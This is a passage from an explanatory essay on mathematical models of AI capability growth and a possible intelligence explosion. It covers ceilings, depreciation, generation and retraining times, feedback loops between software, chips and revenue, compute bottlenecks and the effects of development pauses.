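If the ceiling K in the logistic equation grows at a steady rate h that is lower than g, capability settles at a fixed fraction of the ceiling, 1 − h/g, and then grows at h too. With g at 20% a year and h at 5%, capability stays at three-quarters of the ceiling and grows by 5% a year. The long-run growth rate therefore depends on how quickly people or AI systems find new methods rather than on how quickly they exploit each one.

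Many S-curves in a row can look like one exponential. If each new method eventually multiplies capability by ten and one arrives every three years, capability grows by an average factor of 2.15 a year as long as new methods keep coming. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes such a series in aircraft speed records. Propellers gave way to jets and then to later engines, until the record stalled at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step.

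Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a chain of this kind, in which capability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points. Growth is exponential before the first turning point, slows as each method levels off, and ends after the last turning point. If three methods each contribute 20% a year, growth falls from 60% a year to 40%, then 20%, then zero. But the slowdown follows from assuming that the list of methods is finite and that all of them contribute from the beginning. The theorem cannot show whether researchers will add to the list, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

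In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The reasoning is sound, since a share of spending cannot keep rising forever. But tenfold growth a year means a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same as in the November figures, so this slowdown had not yet appeared.

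When no specific cause of a slowdown is known, Astral Codex Ten proposes using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. By this rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, chance of lasting two more years. The rule is a reasonable guard against announcing a plateau just because one must come eventually. But it uses no information about AI, so even rough knowledge of chip supply or research methods should override it.

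### Ceilings compared with depreciation

A ceiling and depreciation can produce the same curve. In the earlier example, investment of 20 a year and depreciation of 20% gave dA/dt = 20 − 0.2A. Investment of 20 a year with a ceiling of 100 and no depreciation gives dA/dt = 20(1 − A/100), which is the same equation. The curves differ only when investment changes. Both stocks here start at 50, and investment changes at the end of year ten.

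| | Ceiling | Depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 93 | 93 |
| Year 15, investment unchanged | 98 | 98 |
| Year 15, investment doubled | 99 | 161 |
| Year 15, investment stopped | 93 | 34 |

A laboratory at a capability ceiling could close its research department without losing any capability, but doubling its budget would gain it almost nothing. With depreciation, the laboratory has to keep spending to maintain its current capability.

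Depreciation and saturation can also act together. If AI research adds sA(1 − A/K) a year and the stock loses δA, capability levels off at K(1 − δ/s), provided s is larger than δ. With K = 1,000, s = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, it levels off at 667, a third below K. A stock with s = 0.2, no depreciation and a ceiling of 667 would follow the same path. A laboratory whose capability levelled off at 667 therefore could not tell from the curve whether reducing depreciation would raise capability further.

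## The time needed to build each new system

Apart from any ceiling on capability, the time it takes to build each new system limits how fast capability can rise. A new training method speeds up research only after a laboratory has trained, tested and adopted a model that uses it, and the equations so far leave out this delay. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

A continuous equation works well when the steps are short, as in Ord's example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second. In AI development the steps can last months or years. Yearly steps made little difference to the linear model, but they can keep accelerating growth finite.

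### Growth in steps

If dA/dt = A² and the stock starts at 1, it reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose that gains arrive only when a new system is finished, once a year. Each system then adds the square of the current stock:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

With two systems a year, each adds half as much.

| Year | One-year cycles | Half-year cycles | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.6 | Infinite |
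| 2 | 6 | 24 | |
| 3 | 42 | 52,971 | |
| 4 | 1,806 | 984 quadrillion | |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | About 10⁷¹ | |

With one-year cycles, the number of digits in the stock roughly doubles every year once the stock is large, which is doubly exponential growth. But the stock is finite at every date, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. This remains true with shorter cycles, which make the growth happen sooner. With ten cycles a year, the stock is only 6 after one year but has more than 100 digits after two.

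Ord shows that this result holds for every feedback function as long as the cycle length is fixed, even if each gain is exponential in A. It also holds for a continuous equation in which progress depends on the stock a fixed time earlier.

Doubling times can hide this. In the one-year column, the stock takes a year to double at first, but it doubles every 34 days on average in the fifth year and every 17 days in the sixth. The doubling time approaches zero even though every system still takes a year to build. The shrinking doubling time of METR's time horizons is therefore evidence that growth is accelerating, but not that capability will become infinite at a finite date.

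### When shrinking cycles lead to infinity

Infinity in finite time becomes possible again if the cycles get shorter. Call the length of the nth cycle Tₙ and the gain it brings ΔAₙ. Ord's Singularity Theorem states that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

It is not enough for the cycle length to approach zero. It has to fall quickly enough.

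| Successive cycles, in years | Total time |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Unlimited |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Unlimited |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 1.64 years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 2 years |

The condition on gains is much weaker, requiring only that their sum has no limit. Gains of one unit per cycle meet it, and so do shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum never exceeds 2. The continuous test for infinity needed to consider only how gains grow with A, because a continuous equation already assumes a generation time of zero.

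If cycles shrink too slowly, the stock of capability A never becomes infinite, however large the gain from each cycle. In one of Ord's examples, cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after slightly more than two years, but it never becomes infinite. In another example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, but by year 50 it has gained only 69 units. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its first few decades would be.

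Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Solomonoff had reasoned that once AI doubled the community of computer scientists, the time needed to halve the cost of computing would fall from four years to two. In Ord's version, AI does all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

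2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Speed doubles in every cycle and reaches infinity after four years. Moravec later found that weaker improvement would also produce infinite speed in a finite time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the cycles add up to about 3.3 years, but if it is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

Ord's version leaves out the growing amounts of labour and capital that faster chips have required.

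### A minimum cycle time

Ord expects a minimum build time, and the next table applies it to his example. Computer speed starts at 1 and still doubles every cycle.

| Year | No minimum | Three-month minimum | One-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | | 512 | 16 |
| 10 | | 537 million | 512 |

With a minimum cycle time of three months, growth accelerates for three and a half years and then becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year. In general, if each cycle raises capability by a constant proportion q and takes T* years, the growth rate settles at ln(1 + q)/T*. Halving the minimum cycle time doubles this rate.

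Ord divides an explosion of this kind into four phases.

| Phase | What happens | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential |
| 1 | AI does more of the research and cycles get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | AI does all of the research and cycles are near their minimum | Exponential, at a much higher rate |
| 3 | Capability approaches a ceiling | Slowing, as in a logistic curve |

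Phase 2 depends on each cycle raising capability by the same proportion. Ord considers this plausible but allows for other cases. If the proportion rises with capability, as in the equation Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ², growth keeps accelerating after the cycles stop getting shorter, although the minimum cycle time still prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. If each cycle instead adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear.

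Growth without a singularity could still be too fast to manage. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

### How delay limits amplification

Burtsev includes the wait for a new system as a delay, τ, between an improvement and its effect on later research. Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of its expected path. The lead grows if R, the reproduction number, is above 1, and its growth rate λ satisfies

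λ + d = dR × e^(−λτ)

Here d is the rate at which harder research would erode the lead if there were no feedback. It is proportional to the pace of research, so doubling the pace also doubles d. The table uses R = 1.5.

| d, per year | λ with no delay | λ with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.81 |

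Without a delay, λ is d(R − 1), and more research effort raises it without limit. With a delay, λ cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, because a lead can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. Here the limit is 0.405/0.5, or about 0.81 a year. Two cycles a year allow a lead to grow by at most a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. More researchers can get more done during a cycle, but they cannot use the next system until it is built. Cutting the delay to three months would double the limit to 1.62 a year.

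This limit applies to the growth of a lead while R stays constant, not to capability itself. It has little effect at first, because d starts at about 0.08 a year in Burtsev's main scenarios, and research would have to run about 12 times faster before a half-year delay reduced λ by 40%. In his multi-laboratory scenarios, other differences matter more than the delay. Closed laboratories with a delay of 0.3 years take 6.1 years to get from AGI to ASI. An open ecosystem with a delay of 0.5 years takes 2.8 years, because its members share more of their improvements. Burtsev chose these delays as plausible values and did not measure them.

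### Retraining from scratch

The longest part of building a language model is usually pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. For the most capable models, this takes months in large data centres. The research organisation Forethought has published two analyses of whether this training time would prevent an explosion in AI capability driven by better software alone.

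In the main report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect retraining to delay such an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they will fit into eight months.

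This meets the first condition of Ord's theorem only if runs can get shorter indefinitely, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. The totals also cover only training, so any research that cannot overlap with training adds time.

In a separate note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates the delay in two ways. The first starts from his rough estimate that software efficiency must double five times for the pace of progress to double once. With retraining, it must double a sixth time, because halving the length of the training run uses up one doubling. This assumes that research and training happen one after the other, and that training can run efficiently on many chips at once.

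Under the power law, if the growth rate doubles with every N doublings of efficiency, the feedback exponent p is 1 + 1/N, and the time to infinity is N divided by the starting growth rate. Raising N from 5 to 6 therefore makes this time 20% longer, and in an extreme case, raising N from 1 to 2 doubles it.

Davidson's other estimate comes from a spreadsheet. It starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is improving about ten times faster than in 2025. The table gives the number of months until efficiency reaches infinity.

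| N | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles the time if the first run takes 30 days and triples it if it takes 100 days. The delay is more than 20% because the spreadsheet assumes that research speeds up suddenly, while training runs are still long. If AI took over research gradually, laboratories would already have shortened their runs.

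Part of the delay comes from having less computing power for research, not from waiting for a new model. The retraining version splits computing power equally between training and research, while the version without retraining uses all of it for research. Halving the research compute roughly doubles the time by itself, which could account for most of the delay in the 30-day column.

The spreadsheet also assumes that one model is trained continuously rather than retrained from scratch, so each improvement starts to help immediately. Starting again from random weights could take longer. Forethought describes the note as rough, and its figures are not entirely consistent. The gain in training after 200 days is 100-fold in the text but works out to 13-fold from the accompanying table, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

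### Training and release cycles in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that training times would reach that length around May 2027 if the trend continued, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Training runs have a maximum worthwhile length because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve at a combined exponential rate g per year and the model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run of T years has to start T years before that date, when chips and algorithms were e^(−gT) times as effective. The run therefore achieves an amount proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest at T = 1/g. On Epoch AI's figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and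 chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year for the same price, so g is about 1.4 and the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months.

If algorithms improved ten times faster, the same formula would give a training run of about a month. This supports Eth and Davidson's argument that developers would choose shorter runs during an explosion, and it makes the spreadsheet's 30-day column more realistic than its 100-day one. But the formula only gives the run length developers would prefer. Whether they could still train a better model in that time depends on how much their algorithms had improved.

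Releases are much more frequent than nine-month runs would suggest. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, finds that flagship models from seven laboratories came out 38 days apart on average in 2023 and 14 days apart in 2025. The laboratories released 23 in the first half of 2026, or roughly one every eight weeks per laboratory. OpenAI has kept a similar pace since the summer. It made *GPT-5.6* (2026) generally available on 9 July, and GPT-6 Astra was out by 16 September, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported its scores. Willison (2026) discussed the new GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

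The generation time can be longer than the interval between releases because a laboratory can work on several models at once, just as a factory that completes a car every minute takes longer than a minute to build each one. OpenAI describes *GPT-6 Astra*, which arrived about two months after GPT-5.6, as the result of years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Some releases may also be updates to an existing base model. Measuring the generation time would require knowing how long an improvement in one model takes to speed up work on a later one. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

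### Faster cycles without retraining

Developers can improve a model without a new pretraining run by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts or improving its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in particular domains as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase. Ord puts the improvement cycle at seconds for scaffolding, months for pretraining and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology.

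Ord doubts that the shortest cycles could sustain an explosion, because they change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding will probably run out of improvements unless the model inside it also gets better. Suppose better tools can make any base model up to five times as useful, and a new base model three times as useful as the last arrives every year. The tools might deliver their fivefold gain within weeks, but after that usefulness would triple each year, as it would have without them.

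A fivefold gain is also small compared with what an explosion requires. If efficiency must double five times for the pace of research to double, a single fivefold improvement raises the pace by only 38%. An explosion would need the combined gains of many such innovations in areas that matter for AI research.

Short cycles can still help shorten long ones. Better coding agents can speed up the research that goes into the next base model, even if the training run itself takes as long as before. But not all post-training is quick, and Eth and Davidson note signs that it is taking longer and becoming more important for building capabilities. The column without retraining in Davidson's spreadsheet assumes that short cycles provide all the gains. With N at 4.3, it reaches infinity in 8 months, compared with 27 months with retraining. If the gains from short cycles ran out after a few doublings,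 the explosion would start at the faster pace and then slow to the pace of retraining.

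## Compute, researchers and revenue as inputs

So far, training investment has been a single number, I, in units of capability per year. In practice, a laboratory buys chips and hires researchers with money from customers and investors. These inputs grow at different rates, and a shortage of one can leave the others underused.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting each one's growth rate by its share of research spending. They cite estimates that salaries make up around a third of the cost of training a model, that staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and that the total chip stock grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If staff grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and compute makes up the other two-thirds of spending, research effort triples every year. If the growth rate of compute halved, effort would only double every year. The weighting assumes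 that laboratories divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on salaries buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on chips.

### Compute that grows on its own schedule

The easiest way to model compute is to let it grow at a fixed rate whatever happens to AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does this in order to study pauses in AI development. The model covers the period between two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At the start, AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and at the end it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 between them. If a laboratory always puts the same share of its compute into research, the law of motion is

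dF/dt = b × 10^F × √C

C is compute relative to its starting level, and b is the initial pace, about 0.0123 a month. The square root gives research an elasticity of one half with respect to compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, so its growth alone doubles the pace once a year. The factor 10^F is the AI's own contribution, which makes research ten times as productive by the end.

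The period lasts 18 months. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and about 3 to cover the second half. By the end, research is 28 times as fast as at the start, with a factor of 10 from better AI and 2.8 from more compute. Solving the equation with each part removed in turn shows how much that part matters.

| | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing compute and AI feedback | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18 months |
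| Feedback only | 24.0 months | 7.6 months | 32 months |
| Growing compute only | 20.9 months | 9.2 months | 30 months |
| Neither | 40.5 months | 40.5 months | 81 months |

Removing either compute growth or feedback cuts the total by more than half. During the first half of the period, compute growth helps slightly more than feedback because the AI is not yet much better at research than it was at the start.

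The 18 months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes the elasticity, the compute growth and the tenfold gain in productivity. The factor 10^F also guarantees acceleration in the model. Even with compute frozen, F would reach infinity after about 35 months if the equation continued past F = 1. The model is useful for exploring how a pause or a slowdown would change this scenario, but it is not evidence that AI progress will speed up.

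### Pauses while compute keeps growing

In Gan's model, a laboratory that pauses capability research keeps buying chips. If it pauses for 12 months at the start of the period, it resumes with four times as much compute and finishes in 11.2 months, so the pause delays the end by only about 5 months. The same pause at the halfway point delays the end by 10.6 months, because only 3 months of work remain and extra compute can save at most those 3 months.

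Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), applies the same equation to show how a laboratory could use the extra compute. A laboratory that starts a year late can repeat the original path with an eighth of its compute, rather than the half needed by one that starts on time. The three-eighths this frees could go to safety research or customers.

Growing compute also makes a paused leader easier to overtake. Gan gives a rival laboratory or country its own law of motion with an extra source of gains:

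rival's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − rival's capability)

Gan's δ is not a depreciation rate but the share of the gap that the rival closes each month by learning from the leader, about 11%. A rival six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress this way. It learns less as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. If both sides paused for two years, the capability gap would stay the same, but a rival that then secretly resumed would need only 5.7 months to close it, because its compute would have kept growing during the pause.

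Gan's calculation is weak in assuming that chip purchases would continue during a pause. A laboratory that stopped improving its models could lose revenue to competitors or have trouble raising money, and would then buy fewer chips. If every laboratory paused, competitive pressure would ease, but investors might still be less willing to finance new data centres. Either effect would make a pause delay progress for longer than Gan calculates.

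### If compute growth slowed

Compute cannot keep growing threefold a year forever, because spending would eventually exceed what laboratories can raise. A slowdown holds back capability because laboratories train smaller models than they otherwise would. They also run fewer experiments, so algorithms improve more slowly, though this second effect takes years to appear in full.

Suppose that compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, and that research effort grows in line with compute. Suppose also that λ and β in Jones's equation are both 0.5, and that METR's time horizon rises with a fixed power of effective compute. The growth rate of compute then halves, so that compute grows by a factor of 1.7 a year.

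| | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.0× a year | 3.0× a year | 9.0× a year | 3.6 months |
| Just after | 1.7× | 3.0× | 5.2× | 4.8 months |
| Two years later | 1.7× | 2.2× | 3.7× | 6.0 months |
| Eventually | 1.7× | 1.7× | 3.0× | 7.2 months |

Half of the slowdown in the growth rate happens immediately and the rest happens gradually, so a forecaster who looked only at the first few months would underestimate it. In the long run, halving the growth of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because everything in this version of the model ultimately depends on compute. The effect would be smaller if staff also contributed to research and their number kept growing as before.

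Strong feedback changes this result. In Gan's model, when compute doubles every 12 months instead of every 6, the period lengthens only from 18 months to about 22.5. Whether a spending slowdown would halve the pace of progress or delay it by a few months therefore depends on how much research the AI contributes.

METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee reports one objection to this finding, that Anthropic's spending on compute appears to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If spending is the main cause, the acceleration should fade when spending levels off. But rising spending could itself be part of a feedback loop, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

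### Investment that pays for itself

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment depend on what AI earns. It is an integrated assessment model, a type that climate economists use to connect a physical process with the economy. Money goes into chips, chip factories, data centres, and research on hardware and software. These produce effective compute, which automates a growing share of the tasks people do. Automation raises economic output, part of which pays for more AI. The model also includes limits on energy and on the heat that computation releases.

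In GATE, a planner chooses how much to spend, whereas the earlier equations took spending as given. The planner divides output between consumption today and investment that allows more consumption later, to get the highest total value. It orders chips before AI can do much of the work because it knows that AI eventually will. An optional part of the model removes this foresight, so investors learn from results how much compute automation needs. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to discourage investment and lead to a more moderate path.

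GATE's compute stock depreciates by about 30% a year, so part of each year's spending only replaces what is lost. During a boom in which the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, replacement takes only about 20% of purchases. If growth slowed to 20% a year, replacement would take 60%. Revenue that easily finances a boom may therefore leave little for expansion later, even if it never falls.

Building quickly also costs more than building slowly, because factories, grid connections and skilled workers are scarce. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost, and GATE applies one to both compute and ordinary capital. In a textbook version, the extra cost rises with the square of the building speed. For example, with a stock of 100 units and a basic price of 1 per unit, the extra cost could equal the square of the year's additions divided by twice the stock.

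| Units added in a year | Basic price | Extra cost of speed | Total | Growth after 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 4.5 | 34.5 | 0% |
| 60 | 60 | 18 | 78 | 30% |
| 120 | 120 | 72 | 192 | 90% |

Doubling additions from 60 to 120 multiplies the cost by about 2.5. Adjustment costs therefore slow increases in the investment term. They rarely stop growth, but they prevent a sudden jump in revenue from causing an equally sudden jump in compute.

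GATE's simplifications could bias its results in either direction. It treats algorithmic progress as one number, leaves out data, and holds non-AI productivity constant. Its planner also acts for the whole economy, while real laboratories compete and cannot capture every benefit of their research. To account for this, Epoch AI includes an option in which the planner undervalues research.

### Two weak loops can make a strong one

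A growth model in which revenue buys chips has at least two feedback loops. Better software helps produce better software, and it also earns revenue that buys chips for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the condition under which such loops together produce accelerating growth. The condition concerns the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities, and a model with two stocks can illustrate it.

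Let A be software efficiency and C the stock of chips:

dA/dt = k₁ × A^0.6 × C^0.5

dC/dt = k₂ × A^0.5 × C^0.6

The exponents, which are invented for illustration, form this table:

| | Effect on yearly software gains | Effect on yearly chip gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more software efficiency | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| 1% more chips | +0.5% | +0.6% |

With chips fixed, software has a feedback exponent of 0.6, so its growth rate falls. The same is true of chips with software fixed. But if both stocks rise by 1%, both yearly gains rise by 1.1%, which is more than the stocks rose, so both growth rates go up. This 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue. It serves as the feedback exponent p for the whole system, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

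In a less symmetrical table, equal rises in both stocks would produce unequal gains. The eigenvalue then comes from the one mix of increases that produces gains in the same mix. With two stocks there is a shortcut. If neither stock can accelerate alone, the pair accelerates when

(effect of A on C's gains) × (effect of C on A's gains) > (1 − A's own exponent) × (1 − C's own exponent)

The left side of the inequality measures the strength of the feedback from software to chips and back, and the right side measures the strength of diminishing returns. In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which exceeds the right side, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If better software raised chip purchases by only 0.2%, the left side would be 0.10 and growth would slow, since acceleration requires an increase of at least 0.32%.

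If both stocks grow by 20% a year at first, each follows the same path as the earlier single stock with p = 1.1, which took 50 years to reach infinity. In the first ten years software grows 9.3-fold, compared with 4.3-fold if chips stay fixed.

The table also leaves out depreciation. If new chips initially add 20% a year to the stock and depreciation removes 30%, the stock shrinks at first, whatever the eigenvalue is. As with a single stock, a system of several stocks has to start high enough for its gains to exceed its losses.

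Davidson and colleagues apply the condition to a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A little automation of chip research, for example, can offset the diminishing returns that would slow progress if only software research were automated.

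Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier and purely qualitative account, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgments, but their order makes sense because building more factories suffers less from diminishing returns than searching for new ideas does. Building factories also takes much longer, so chip production is the slowest of the three loops.

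Cunningham and colleagues add a loop that involves no algorithmic progress. Better models earn more revenue, which buys more training compute, which makes better models. They point out that this already happens inside individual companies, each of which can buy more chips without much effect on the price. If the whole industry bought more chips, prices would rise, as GATE's adjustment costs imply. A company's own experience could therefore make the loop look stronger than it is for the industry as a whole.

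The meaning of "self-sustaining" growth depends on whether revenue counts as an outside input. A laboratory whose growth would slow on a fixed set of chips may still accelerate if it can spend its earnings on more chips. An export ban or a shortage of electricity would break this loop between revenue and chips, but a loop that ran entirely through software would continue.

### How easily researchers replace compute

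The power-law terms in these equations allow unlimited AI labour to make up for a shortage of chips. AI research may not work like that, because testing ideas takes compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher by σ%.

Suppose compute and labour contribute equally at the start and compute then stays fixed. The table shows total research effort, relative to its starting level, as labour increases.

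| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and extra researchers add nothing without more of it. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles research effort when compute is fixed. For any σ below 1, there is a limit to how far labour alone can raise research effort, and economists call the inputs complements. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

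The columns for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2.58 differ by only 10% when labour doubles, but by a factor of 18 when it increases a hundredfold. Experience with modest staffing changes is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a hundredfold increase in AI labour.

The limit also depends strongly on how far σ is below 1. If σ is 0.8, unlimited labour would multiply effort by 16, and if it is 0.9, by 512. An elasticity slightly below 1 would therefore still allow a very large explosion, though not an infinite one.

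*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds σ to Jones's equation and assumes that compute is fixed and that AI can fully replace a human researcher. The condition for efficiency growth to accelerate then takes three forms, which the table gives in terms of r, the returns to research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
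| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's share |
| Below 1 | Ideas must get easier to find |

If labour's share is a half, the middle case requires r above 2. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible. If ideas got easier to find as efficiency rose, a fixed number of human researchers would already produce an explosion without AI.

### Two estimates that disagree

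Whitfill and Wu then estimate σ from 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages over this period, and they measure how much compute per employee rose in response.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. At that value, doubling wages relative to the price of compute multiplies compute per employee by about 6, so spending on compute triples relative to spending on staff. If the inputs were complements, cheaper compute would have raised the share of the companies' budgets spent on staff.

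But models also grew, so testing an idea on a model close to the current best takes more compute each year. The second version of the analysis therefore replaces raw compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as would be expected if they cannot replace experiments with people. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

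The two estimates differ by more than random error can explain. Even allowing for uncertainty in the data, σ would be above about 1.3 in the first version and below about 0.7 in the second. Either estimate would settle the question if its version of research were correct.

The data do not strongly support either raw compute or frontier experiments as the right input. Raw compute is easier to measure, but accounting for model size completely changes the result, which should not happen if raw compute were the right input. Whitfill and Wu treat both estimates with caution, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

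Whitfill and Wu's most damaging assumption is that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year. They could find no yearly figures for research compute, so they based this ratio on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. It also means that the second regression has training compute on both sides, and that its estimate comes from how staff numbers changed with relative prices.

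The one-third ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments. The definitions may differ, since "experiments" there includes any training that did not end up in a released model. But if the share of compute used for experiments changed over the decade, the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong.

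Even perfect complements might not stop an explosion if experiments could get smaller. Researchers could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on models a thousandth of the frontier size, provided the results carried over to full scale. Whitfill and Wu hold constant the ability to predict large-scale results from small experiments. An AI that kept getting better at this would relax the limit, although nobody has measured how fast that could happen.

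Some algorithmic knowledge may also depreciate as models get larger. Whitfill and Wu mention that an algorithm suited to GPT-2 might work badly for GPT-4. If so, this depreciation would occur whenever compute grew, but not during a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

### Growth spurts

A bottleneck can also arise inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, and suppose that AI helps improve only one of them. As that process needs less compute, it makes up a smaller share of the total, and further improvements to it matter less.

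Suppose the process that AI can improve uses 90% of the compute. A 1% improvement in that process makes further improvements 0.7% larger directly, and a 1% improvement in the whole system adds another 0.8% through more capable AI. Growth in overall efficiency accelerates while the last column is above 1.

| Improvement in the AI-assisted process | Overall improvement | Its share of compute | Total elasticity |
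|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% | 1.32 |
| 3.5× | 2.8× | 72% | 1.00 |
| 10× | 5.3× | 47% | 0.55 |
| 100× | 9.2× | 8% | −0.15 |

Acceleration ends when the whole system is 2.8 times as efficient as before, far short of the tenfold limit. Someone who measured the feedback at the start would find it well above 1 and could wrongly predict an explosion.

A low ceiling has the same effect. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, AI research can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an improvement takes little compute, such as making models run faster, and least in choosing a new architecture, where a test may require a large training run. A spurt could restart if AI learned to improve the part that was limiting progress.

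### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, makes the most detailed informal case that such bottlenecks will dominate. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he accepted that AI would become central to building AI and that 2026 would feel like a huge step. But he expected progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because friction would reduce the gains from each cycle of AI improving AI.

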